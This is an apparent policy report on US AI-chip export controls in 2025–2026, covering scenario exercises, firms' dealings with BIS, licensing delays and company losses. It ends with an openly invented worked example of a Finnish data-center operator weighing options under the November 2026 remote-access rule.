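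Phadnis and colleagues cite a field study that linked scenario planning with faster company growth and higher profits, but they point out that strong companies may simply be more likely to use it. Evidence on tabletop exercises is even more limited. The 2024 review *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* found only three papers on assessing participants and six that evaluated the exercise itself.

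The experiments suggest that scenarios can get experienced people to reconsider a choice and may make them somewhat keener on options they can change later. An operator who faces new chip rules every few months has good reason to want such options but would have to pay for them, and none of these studies measured whether they were worth the price.

### Published scenarios and the events of 2025 and 2026

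The abandonment of the Diffusion Rule, paid chip sales to China and the suspension of Anthropic's models are a fairly hard test of scenario exercises, because few people expected any of them in detail.

*Intelligence Rising* came closest to anticipating the end of the Diffusion Rule. In October 2024, before BIS had published the rule, Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that American elections often disrupted long-term AI policy in their games. Seven months later, a new administration dropped the rule, which had been its predecessor's main AI export rule. But an exporter could not have used this general pattern to predict which rule would go or when. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique rather than a scenario, predicted that the rule would backfire by pushing countries such as Malaysia and India toward technology led by China. That gave readers a reason to doubt that the rule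 would last, but the prediction was about its effects.

The clearest omission from GO-Science's scenarios is the US policy of allowing sales of a better chip to China, its main rival, in return for a share of the revenue. Three of the five scenarios mention trade controls that limit the supply of chips or other AI inputs, but none of the three describes this policy. It was already six months old when GO-Science published them.

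Analysts did estimate the consequences once the policy was known. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated in January that China could acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if Washington allowed every chip that newly qualified. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, estimated that sales at the full cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250% above its projected 2026 level. BIS's approvals came very close to the lower CNAS figure, but few of the chips had reached the mainland by early November. Both estimates were upper limits based on the American rule, and the shortfall was largely due to Chinese import policy. A scenario team that had treated that policy as a separate uncertainty would have had to consider a case in which the chips piled up in Hong Kong.

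GO-Science published its scenarios three days after Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, so it presumably wrote them without knowing about the letter. In its Take-Off scenario, a partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best models from 2029. Close allies such as Britain get limited access several months after the US government, and the public waits several months more. The US government did come to decide who may use a frontier model, but the date and method differed from the scenario. The June letter led Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale, and Americans as well as foreigners lost access.

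RAND's players had already faced, in a different crisis, the same difficulties that officials faced in June 2026. The players had to judge a company's technical claims quickly, saw that the government had no settled way of dealing with AI developers, and considered bypassing its usual procedures. An official who had played the game would have had some practice with the choice, although the game did not predict the dispute with Anthropic.

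By contrast, anyone following legislation could have seen the November rule on remote access coming without a scenario. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described growing interest in Congress in restricting cloud access as a sign that controls would reach beyond the point of shipment. The House had passed its bill the month before. Scenarios are more useful for changes that are not in any pending bill, but the published sets got at most the direction of those changes right. That may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to keep a backup model, but not for a landlord who needs to know whether an interruption will last 18 days or three years.

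### Vagueness and the authors' own opinions

GO-Science assigns no probabilities to its scenarios and says that the future may contain elements of all of them. Critics can object that such a set can't be wrong, because one scenario covers slower AI progress, another covers faster progress, and any mixture also counts. The usual reply, as RAND researcher Rich Girven writes, is that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness".

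Scenario exercises can reasonably be defended as preparation rather than forecasting, but then they should be judged by whether they change what people do. Organizers could make this easy to check by recording participants' choices before and after, as Phadnis and colleagues did, and by publishing dated signposts. GO-Science asks policy teams to decide for themselves what to measure. A team that writes down "by June 2027, a second American model needs a license for foreign users" can later check whether it read events correctly.

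The other common objection is that scenarios only repeat what their designers already believe. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* admit that they designed the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the report, and that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. They also recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. When players tried something new, a facilitator decided whether it worked. The patterns that recurred across the 43 games therefore partly reflect the facilitators' judgment.

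They took some precautions. A colleague who had not run any games led the review, and each facilitator listed lessons separately before they compared notes. They also report that running the games changed their minds, making them more worried about a war over AI and more open to an outcome in which China wins the race but leaves other states their independence. These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the facilitators had been sharing experiences for years.

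Players also bring their own opinions. In RAND's Two Moonshots game, those who feared falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or slowing China's, while those who feared AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The game does not seem to have brought the two groups together, but it showed what they disagreed about, which is more useful to a government than a vague consensus.

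In the port workshop, experts who spent a morning working with one scenario tended to shift toward whatever suited it, so whoever writes the scenario has some influence over the vote. Phadnis and colleagues dealt with this by giving groups different scenarios and making them explain their choices to one another. A company could do the same cheaply. It could ask its sales staff to write the scenario in which export rules tighten and its lawyers to write the one in which they loosen, so that each group has to take seriously the future it is least inclined to expect.

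## How firms deal with the authorities, and what it has gained them

Besides preparing for new rules, companies that depend on export licenses ask BIS what the existing rules mean, apply for permission, comment on regulations, report their own violations, offer security measures and lobby. In 2025 and 2026 chip makers got several policies reversed this way, but the reversals brought them far fewer sales than they had hoped.

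### Six ways to approach BIS

| Channel | Timing | What the company discloses | Legal certainty | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | 30 days under BIS's regulations | The planned deal, in writing | BIS's reading of its rules, but no promise of a license | BIS later changes its view |
| License application | 90 days by law, often longer | The item, buyer and use, and sometimes the buyer's own customers | Permission for the stated shipments, with conditions | The customer gives up waiting, or Congress publishes the details |
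| Public comment | 60 days for the November 2026 rule | Whatever the company chooses to make public | None | The rule is already in force |
| Voluntary disclosure | Full account within 180 days of the first notice | The violation and related past deals | A lower penalty, but no immunity | BIS gets evidence it lacked |
| Early security commitment | Any time, often after months of talks | Owners, customers and suppliers | Only what a license or agreement says | The government withdraws the benefit |
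| Lobbying | Any time | Spending, topics and agencies contacted, each quarter | None | The next official reverses the decision |

Cloud companies could rely on the January 2009 opinion on rented computing power for almost 18 years without applying for anything. However, the opinion did not stop BIS from changing the rule or from claiming that some of the renting had already been illegal.

Companies can also phone or email BIS. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 says that its exporter office answered 35,516 such inquiries that year, 4,755 more than the year before. These answers are quicker but don't bind the agency. Neither service is dependable during a government shutdown. FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog* reports that BIS put advisory opinions on hold during one. An exporter could request an emergency license, but only with a statement from the customer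 that its need was urgent, for example because a factory would otherwise stop. The exporter's own lost revenue did not count.

A company that reports its own violation can expect a smaller fine. For large shipments, the maximum civil penalty is twice their value, so $10 million of illegal exports could bring a $20 million fine. If the company reported the violation itself, BIS's guidelines start the calculation at no more than $10 million for an egregious violation and no more than $5 million for a less serious one. This discount has become more valuable as penalties have risen. By BIS's count, civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, the statutory maximum of $252 million.

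Data-center operators have a particular reason to hesitate before reporting a past violation to BIS. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to use, service, move or finance an item they know was exported illegally. An operator who tells BIS that its supplier should have had a license in 2024 has put that knowledge in writing and, unlike an exporter whose goods left years ago, may then need BIS's permission to keep the chips running.

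Early security commitments produced the best single result. G42 gave up its Chinese equipment, accepted Microsoft's conditions and eventually got American chips. But the government can withdraw an approval. In September 2025, BIS revoked the approvals that had let Korean and Taiwanese companies import American equipment for their chip factories in China without individual licenses. It now requires licenses and limits the factories' capacity and technology. Anthropic's work with the government on Fable's safeguards also did not prevent the June letter. The Treasury's planned Known Investor Program does not guarantee a faster decision in return for early disclosure.

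### Waiting for a license

BIS has nine days to do its first review of an application. It may then refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to senior committees. BIS must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, though a few kinds of delay don't count toward the 90 days, such as the time an applicant takes to answer questions. An applicant doesn't get a license automatically when the 90 days run out.

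Export licensing largely stopped soon after President Trump took office. BIS began pausing many reviews around 5 February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). An industry official with more than two decades of experience said they had never seen anything like it. The pause lasted months, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics in April 2026.

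Estimates of how long an export license now takes vary by source. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 technology exporters, mostly large semiconductor firms, between January and March 2026.

| Applications | Days |
|---|---|
| All those BIS processed, fiscal 2023 | 38 (average) |
| All those BIS processed, 2024 | 60 (average) |
| All those BIS processed, 2025 | 62 (average) |
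| Chips for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK, first half of 2025 | 76 (average, from industry) |
| CSIS survey, 7 firms without China as a primary market | 135 (median) |
| CSIS survey, 20 firms with China as a primary market | 210 (median) |

BIS's own figures show that nearly all of the increase in average processing time from 38 to 62 days had happened by 2024, under President Biden, though critics usually blame the present administration. However, BIS averages only the applications it has processed, so the average can be low even when undecided applications have waited a year or more. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 31% of companies in a July 2026 US-China Business Council survey had licenses pending for one to two years.

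Both surveys probably overstate the typical delay, because trade associations distributed one and ran the other, and companies with grievances had more reason to answer. Each also had only 31 respondents. But by its own count, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, down from nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023. A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that companies had applied less often and that the agency had lost time to a 43-day shutdown.

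Staff losses and top officials' control over individual cases are the other likely causes. BIS had 101 fewer employees by April 2026 than in 2024, a 19% drop, and at least 15 licensing officers had left. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. The person familiar with the agency acknowledged that control was tighter but denied that it had caused a backlog.

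Companies that apply for export licenses can no longer be sure of confidentiality. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the Export Control Reform Act to publish the H200 approvals. The records list the buyers and their quantities, down to 4,000 chips for the carmaker BYD, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Since 2025 BIS has also had to report to Congress each year on certain applications involving blacklisted companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

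### What companies say the rules have cost them

Nvidia's loss on the H20 is the best documented. The company warned in April 2025 that the new license requirement would cost it $5.5 billion. It then recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue that quarter, for chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Nvidia also said that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD took charges of about $800 million on the MI308, its chip for China.

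The charges are firmer evidence than the lost sales because an auditor can check what a warehouse of H20s cost and whether anyone else wants them. A forecast of lost sales assumes that Chinese customers would have kept buying, but Beijing turned against the H20 that summer, so some of the later sales would have been lost anyway.

Nvidia's lobbying got the ban lifted within three months. By late October 2025, it had made only about $50 million from H20s under the licenses it received (Nvidia, 2025), roughly 1% of the charge. The 15% promised to the government would have come to $7.5 million. Nvidia lost a large market to the restrictions but has kept growing. Even with no Chinese data-center chips in its forecast, it expects revenue of $130 billion in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That is more than twice what it earned in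 the quarter to October 2025.

Nvidia warns investors in its filings that trade rules could affect its ability to ship products and meet its contracts (TipRanks). Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so they do not show how likely a loss is. The figures in the filings can be more useful. Fortune (2025) reports that revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore rose 80% in a year to $10.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025. This could look like evidence of diversion, but Nvidia said that it almost always shipped these products elsewhere, and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-center revenue it billed there. An invoice address is a poor guide to a chip's location, but Nvidia's explanation doesn't show where the American customers installed the chips either.

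Cloud companies' losses are harder to find than chip makers'. A chip maker that loses a market may have to write off the stock it made for that market. A cloud company can rent the same machines to someone else, so its loss is a few idle weeks or a lower price, which it rarely reports separately. Chinese cloud companies have been more explicit about their losses. Alibaba canceled the planned spin-off of its cloud business in November 2023 and blamed American chip restrictions.

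### What they asked for on the Diffusion Rule

American technology companies did not all want the same thing from BIS in early 2025.

| Company | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Oracle | Opposed the rule as a whole | BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and repealed it in November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Wanted to end the caps on tier 2 countries but keep the security standards | The caps went, and security conditions came back country by country |
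| Anthropic | Supported the rule, with a smaller license-free allowance and more chips for countries that signed security agreements | The rule went, but Gulf governments made such agreements, and five countries lost license-free access in November 2026 |

Nvidia and Oracle were the first to get what they wanted. Over the following eighteen months, American policy moved somewhat closer to what Microsoft and Anthropic had proposed, though there is no evidence that officials were following either company.

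The formal comments are very unlikely to have decided the matter, because BIS announced that it was dropping the rule while companies could still submit them. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and allied governments, and the new administration had its own objections to a Biden rule. All three opposed the rule, so it is impossible to say how much the companies contributed.

Lobbying reports don't show what firms have gained from dealing with the authorities. American law requires companies to report each quarter roughly how much they spent on lobbying, which topics they raised and which agencies they contacted, but not what they asked for. It exempts contacts about proceedings that the government must keep confidential, which arguably covers talks about a license application. The reports can therefore show that a chip maker lobbied the Commerce Department on export controls,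 but not whether it asked for a different threshold.

Comments on the November 2026 rule may have more effect, because BIS has left several points unclear, including which sites count as linked. But operators with Chinese tenants have to comply or get a license before BIS is likely to respond.

### Contracts, tenants and sites

Companies that cannot change a rule try to settle in advance who bears the loss if it blocks a sale. Nvidia required Chinese customers to pay in full up front for H200s, with no cancellations, changes or refunds, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*. This left buyers with the risk that Washington or Beijing would stop the delivery. The terms protected Nvidia from being left with unsold chips but may have lost it sales, because many buyers preferred not to order until the licenses were settled.

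A smaller supplier rarely has that power. After the November rule, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia B300 chips, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Who bears such a loss depends on the lease's terms on changes in the law. A&O Shearman finds that data-center contracts now specify how the parties will share the cost of new rules and who approves the spending. Some include tables that assign each compliance task to one party or both. The law firm advises against broad promises to obey all regulations or to compensate the other side for every breach, and it warns that big cloud companies can often change their standard terms without asking the tenant.

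Morgan Lewis adds that a lease should say who must supply the information BIS wants in a license application. That can be awkward with Chinese customers, who may not be able to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them. The firm suggests that each side instead promise to give the other accurate information for complying with any laws that might apply.

A tenant's signed statement is no longer enough to protect an operator. BIS can penalize a company that was aware of a "high probability" of a violation, and Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement with $140 million in penalties as the first to rest on that standard. BIS's warning signs include a customer that will not say where its parent company is based and a cloud company that cannot confirm that none of its users is headquartered in China. Morgan Lewis recommends a written procedure that applies the same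 questions to every customer, since many of the operator's judgments will turn out to be wrong and it will need to show that it made them carefully.

Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several linked sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers. This makes it easier to stay under 12,000,000 TPP and to prove it, but idle chips on one side then can't be used to cover a shortage on the other.

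Moving chips to another country is of limited use against American rules, because the rules still apply there. A Malaysian operator could send H100s to a German company's site in Germany without a license under the destination rules, but since November it would need one to bring them back. Having sites in several countries helps more against local problems, such as power shortages or drone attacks, than against BIS, and it also helps against demands from a host government. Microsoft has promised to store European customers' data within member states and to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud services. It has also given its European operations a board of European nationals. These promises might delay an American order, but Microsoft would have to comply if it lost in court.

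Firms most commonly adjust by planning for delays. In the CSIS survey, 85% of companies allowed for them when planning sales, 40% had hired outside advisers to help get licenses, and 20% were reorganizing their business to avoid certain controlled categories. Every respondent complained about the length of reviews, and 71% also complained about a lack of transparency, which makes delays harder to plan for.

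### Expertise or privileged access?

Supporters of regular contact point out that BIS has to write rules about machines that the industry understands better than it does. Six technical advisory committees used to bring company engineers and officials together, but BIS has reportedly stopped most of their meetings since 2025. CSIS's respondents said the agency lacked staff with enough semiconductor knowledge. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* finds that BIS engaged less with the public and processed licenses more slowly over this period.

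In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule without first publishing a draft, extending its blacklist overnight to companies at least 50% owned by a blacklisted company. China cited the rule when it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, and BIS soon suspended the rule for a year. Bloomberg's sources say BIS's career staff had warned that the rule would be hard to implement, though a person familiar with the agency disputes this. If staff did warn BIS, the problem was mainly that it didn't act on advice it already had.

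Companies also share knowledge selectively. A chip designer has good reason to tell BIS that a limit will catch harmless gaming cards, but little reason to add that a slightly slower chip will still train excellent models. BIS learned this about the H800 only after Nvidia had begun selling it.

The opposite worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. There is some evidence that companies get private access to officials. Bloomberg reported that Kessler told companies complaining about delays to call him to get a license approved. Several firms in the CSIS survey had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out the status of an application, which is harder for small companies to afford. The January 2026 limit for sales to China was just above the level of AMD's chip, and the November rule exempts American-owned companies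 from a license that their Malaysian competitors need.

Private terms make such advantages hard to judge. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS for part of Trump's first term, praised the confidential conditions in the Saudi and UAE deals as stricter than Biden's caps, but outsiders cannot compare them. Senator Elizabeth Warren alleges in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS gave G42 license-free access to advanced chips after UAE officials and entities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses. The timing is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the investments led to the access, and Washington had been negotiating with G42 since the Biden administration.

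Full regulatory capture doesn't fit the record well. An agency the industry controlled would be unlikely to have revoked the Korean and Taiwanese approvals, fined Applied Materials the legal maximum or left exporters waiting seven months. Nvidia had as much access as any company, yet it suddenly lost the H20 market, and in November 2026 many of its customers' Chinese tenants were put at risk.

The evidence better supports a narrower criticism, that a few senior officials have wide discretion and use it mostly in private. Companies that can reach them have gained most when they wanted something the president also wanted, such as an end to the Diffusion Rule or more sales in the Gulf. Access has not given these companies lasting rules, and it is unknown whether it gets them licenses sooner. CSIS wants BIS to publish its processing times regularly. If BIS also broke them down by applicant size,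 anyone could check whether small companies wait longer.

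## A worked scenario plan for a data-center operator, December 2026

The operator in this example and its prices, contracts and profits are invented. It is a Finnish company with 4,000 H100 chips at one site, which it rents out at $3 an hour each. Two of its tenants have Chinese parent companies. One rents 900 chips and the other 600. Together these chips total 23.7 million TPP, nearly twice the 12 million above which the November rule requires a license. Finland isn't one of the five newly listed countries, so without these tenants the company could keep buying American chips freely.

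The company has also ordered new chips for an extension it is building for European customers. The rule as worded also affects this order, because a supplier needs a license to ship to any data center that it knows is above the threshold, whoever will use the chips. It is 1 December 2026, and the 90-day period for existing operators ends in eleven weeks.

### Three options

- **A, apply:** ask BIS for a license now, and keep the two tenants after 17 February only if BIS has granted it.
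- **B, replace:** end both contracts now and rent the 1,500 chips to customers with no link to China.
- **C, reduce:** cut the two tenants to 750 chips between them, or 11.9 million TPP, and rent the other 750 elsewhere.

The size of the cut in option C depends on whether an operator must count separate Chinese-owned customers together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on this point. If the operator need not count them together, only the larger tenant is over the limit, and moving 143 chips would be enough. The company plans for the stricter reading, which WilmerHale also adopts, because it could lose the chips for the extension if it guesses wrong.

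Option B takes more care than it seems, because the company also has to ask its new customers whether they provide models to Chinese companies.

### Four scenarios and what each option earns

Each scenario describes what BIS does to operators of this kind, so it can happen whichever option the company picks.

- **Licenses granted:** BIS approves most such applications by 17 February.
- **Licenses refused:** BIS turns them down or has not decided by then, which has the same effect.
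- **Rule softened:** after reading the comments, BIS suspends the 90-day deadline and raises the threshold to 26.9 million TPP, the old license-free allowance under the Diffusion Rule.
- **Rule tightened:** BIS halves the threshold to 6 million TPP and stops new chips from going to operators that have been serving Chinese-owned tenants on a large scale.

The table gives the company's profit over two years, in millions of dollars.

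| Option | Granted | Refused | Softened | Tightened | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, apply | 100 | −60 | 110 | −80 | 17.5 |
| B, replace | 40 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 41.25 |
| C, reduce | 70 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 55 |

The company expects to earn $100 million if nothing changes. Replacing both tenants would reduce that by $60 million. The 1,500 chips would stand idle for six months, losing $20 million in rent, then rent for $2 an hour instead of $3 for the remaining eighteen months, losing another $20 million. Breaking the contracts would cost about $20 million more. Option C moves half as many chips, so it costs half as much.

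A refusal does the most damage under option A. The tenants leave in February, when other refused operators are also looking for new customers, and the company loses about $75 million in rent and contract payments. The extension has also gone without chips, and its European customers have signed with someone else, which costs the company another $85 million. Under option C a refusal costs less, but the remaining tenants bargain for lower rents because they see that they can't expand.

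If BIS softens the rule, the tenants can expand to about 1,700 chips in all, so option A earns slightly more than $100 million. If BIS tightens it, the company has to cut its tenants' chips a second time under option C, to 378, while under option B it has none left to cut.

### The regret table

The same profits give each option's regret. If BIS refuses licenses, option C earns the most, $50 million. Option A loses $60 million, so its regret is 50 − (−60) = $110 million. Option B earns $40 million, so its regret is $10 million.

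| Option | Granted | Refused | Softened | Tightened | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, apply | 0 | 110 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| B, replace | 60 | 10 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| C, reduce | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Option C has the smallest maximum regret. It is the best choice in only one scenario, but it is never more than $30 million behind the best option. It also has the highest average payoff if the four scenarios are equally likely.

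A company deep in debt might still prefer option B. Regret measures how much worse a choice turned out than the best alternative, but a lender cares more about whether the borrower can pay. If this company owed $35 million over the two years, option B would cover the debt in all four scenarios, while option C would leave it short in the tightened scenario.

### How likely a license has to be

Nobody knows the real odds, so it is more useful to ask what odds would change the decision. Let *p* be the probability of a favorable scenario, in which BIS either grants licenses or softens the rule. Assume that the two favorable scenarios are equally likely, as are the two unfavorable ones. Option A then averages 105 in the favorable scenarios and −70 in the unfavorable ones, while option C averages 75 and 35.

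- A earns 105*p* − 70(1 − *p*)
- C earns 75*p* + 35(1 − *p*)

These are equal when 30*p* = 105(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 105/135, or about 78%. The company should therefore rely on a license only if it is quite confident of a favorable outcome. The same calculation for options B and C gives 13%, so replacing the tenants has the higher average only if the company is nearly sure of an unfavorable outcome. Between 13% and 78%, option C has the highest average.

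The record on licensing makes 78% look too high. By law, BIS would have until 1 March, twelve days after the deadline, to answer an application filed on 1 December. At the median wait that exporters to China reported in CSIS's survey, the answer would come at the end of June. BIS might move faster for applications under this rule, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a law-firm alert, notes that BIS hasn't said which factors it will weigh or what happens to operators whose applications are still pending when the 90 days end.

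A softer rule would also have to come within weeks of the comment period closing. BIS can act quickly, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule about two months after issuing it (BIS, 2025). But that followed Chinese retaliation, so a softer rule may depend more on talks between Washington and Beijing than on a Finnish company's comments.

### One payoff that changes the choice

The most worrying figure is the 20 that option C earns if BIS tightens the rule. The company's chip supplier might see 750 chips rented to Chinese-owned tenants, just under the limit, and decide the site is too risky to supply. The extension would then stall as it does under option A, and the 20 might become −40.

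Option C's average would then fall to 40, slightly below option B's 41.25, and its largest regret would rise from 30 to 80, against 65 for B. Replacing the tenants would be the better choice by both methods. It becomes the better choice by regret once the payoff drops below −25, and by average once it drops below −35, so the methods give different answers between those two figures.

The company can partly settle this before it decides by asking its supplier in writing whether it would ship to a site with 11.9 million TPP rented to Chinese-owned customers, since a refusal would settle the decision.

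The refusal figure for option A looks more alarming but matters much less. Option A would have to earn more than $90 million after a refusal, almost as much as with a license, before its average passed option C's. Better contracts wouldn't put option A ahead either. Katten recommends that operators write in the right to suspend or end a lease that violates export rules. If the company already had that right, it would save the $20 million in contract payments under option B and $10 million under option C. Option A would also lose less after a refusal, but not nearly enough.

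### Signposts and dated actions

The company chooses option C and starts looking for customers for 750 chips. It offers them six-month leases, so that it can return chips to the old tenants if the rule changes. It could also apply for a license at the same time. That would combine the security of option C with some of the gain from a grant, at the price of showing BIS its customer records. It then watches for these events:

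| Date | Signpost | Action |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 January 2027 | The new Congress takes up a bill on remote access | If either chamber passes one, sign no new lease with a Chinese-owned tenant that runs past 2027 |
| 10 January | The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is due to end | Check both tenants' owners against the blacklist beforehand; if the rule returns and covers one, take legal advice before serving it further |
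| 19 January | Comments close | File before then, asking BIS to count customers separately; if BIS has not moved the deadline by 20 January, sign the replacement leases |
| 10 February | The company's own deadline | Cut the two tenants to 750 chips and check the usage logs for a week |
| 17 February | The 90 days end | Save a dated record showing no more than 757 H100s in use by Chinese-owned customers |
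| No fixed date | First license decisions | After a grant to a similar operator, press its own application and offer chips back as short leases end; after a refusal, let the remaining Chinese-owned leases run out |

The date for the Affiliates Rule comes from PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, an automated summary of federal notices, so the company should confirm it in the Federal Register. In Congress, the company should watch for a successor to the Remote Access Security Act. Such a bill might not change the threshold, but it would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority, and the company could no longer hope to wait for a court to strike the rule down. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip exports, which would make some kind of bill more likely.

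License decisions are the hardest signpost to track because BIS doesn't normally publish them. The company would have to rely on its supplier, its lawyers, the trade press or another committee chairman who releases the records. It should decide in advance how much evidence is enough to act on. For example, one license granted to an operator whose only Chinese-owned tenant is a carmaker would be weak evidence of how BIS would treat an operator whose tenant trains language models.

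### The same exercise at BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can choose among the four scenarios, but it can't know how operators and their tenants will react. The comment period gives it a reason to try out alternatives on cases like this one. BIS wants to stop companies from getting around its chip controls through third countries, but it also wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business.

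The table compares four versions of the threshold. The last column shows how many unconnected operators a Chinese company would need for 10,000 H100s if no other Chinese-owned tenant used the same operators.

| Threshold | Most H100s the operator can rent to Chinese-owned tenants | Chips the Finnish company must move | Operators needed for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million TPP, all such tenants together | 378 | 1,122 | 27 |
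| 12 million, all together | 757 | 743 | 14 |
| 12 million for each tenant | 757 per tenant | 143 | 14 |
| 26.9 million, all together | 1,699 | None | 6 |

Counting tenants separately would help the Finnish company almost as much as the higher threshold, and a single Chinese company would still need 14 operators. But one large site could then serve dozens of Chinese companies with 757 chips each. BIS would also have to treat companies with the same ultimate parent as one tenant. Otherwise, a group could multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

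BIS could instead exempt chips weak enough to qualify for the case-by-case review of sales to China that BIS (2026) introduced in January. An H100 qualifies. Licensing the sale of an H200 to Shenzhen while restricting the rental of a weaker chip in Finland is odd, especially since BIS could cut off the rental later. But without the volume cap and buyer checks that apply to those sales, an exemption would let Chinese companies rent as many older chips as they could find.

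A narrower exemption would let operators that apply by a certain date carry on and receive chips until BIS decides. Suppose this turned the company's $60 million loss after a refusal into a $10 million profit. Option A would beat option C above a probability of 70% instead of 78%. The exemption would be fairer to applicants but would probably not change what this company does. It would also give every operator a reason to apply, however weak its case, and BIS is short of licensing staff.

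BIS could also remove a contradiction in the exception for recommender systems. The rule itself excludes computing power used only for such systems, but according to Katten, BIS writes in the introduction that their operators may continue for 90 days and then need a license. If the Finnish company's smaller tenant used its 600 chips to run an online shop's recommendations, the company could not safely leave those chips out of its count.

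To choose among these versions, BIS would need to know how rented capacity is spread among operators. If ten large operators each rented 10,000 H100s to Chinese-owned companies and ninety small ones each rented 1,500, raising the threshold to 26.9 million TPP would exempt 135,000 of the 235,000 chips, or 57%. With only ten small operators, it would exempt 13%. The first case would leave a serious gap in the rule, while in the second BIS could spare the small operators and still cover most of the chips.

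BIS would also have to find out how much of this capacity trains models and how much runs finished ones, and where tenants go when they lose it. If they move to data centers in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover, a low threshold mainly shifts business from Finnish landlords to American ones. License applications and comments will supply some of this information, though mostly from companies that have decided to stay in the business. The new monthly reports won't help, because they cover only deliveries to American-owned companies in the five listed countries.

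### What the plan leaves out

Option B looks safest partly because the tightened scenario is too mild. If the commerce secretary added Finland to the five listed countries, the chips for the extension would need a license under every option, and replacing the tenants would no longer guarantee $40 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent remarks by the president about restricting American companies' data centers abroad. Nobody knows what will come of the remarks, but they could bring the Finnish company new customers or be an early sign of stricter treatment of everyone.

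The table also leaves out past chip use. The two tenants now use 37.5% of the company's chips, but suppose that in 2024 one of them used 700 of the first 1,000. BIS claims that such a majority share already required a license, so applying for one now could draw attention to those early contracts. The company should have a lawyer review them before it files anything.

The plan also treats the scenarios as mutually exclusive, though real events may combine them. BIS could grant a license in February and tighten the rule in June. A fuller plan would model such sequences and include the value of being able to change course, which would probably strengthen the case for option C because of its short leases. The payoffs depend on competitors too. If every operator in Europe dropped its Chinese-owned tenants in the same month, the 750 chips would take longer than six months to rent.

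An option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the company had also considered buying up used chips as a bet on a shortage, with payoffs of −10, 0, −10 and 120. No sensible manager would choose this option, since it averages only 25. But it raises the best result in the tightened scenario from 40 to 120, which raises option C's largest regret to 100 and option B's to 80. Option B would now win on regret, only because the list includes an option that nobody would choose. The averages for A, B and C don't change, which is a good reason to calculate both averages and regret.

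Finally, the table counts only the company's money. It leaves out what the tenants do with the chips, which is the reason for the rule. A tenant that works for the Chinese military pays the same $3 an hour as one that trains shopping assistants. A company that suspected a tenant of such military work would have reason to end the contract regardless of the averages.
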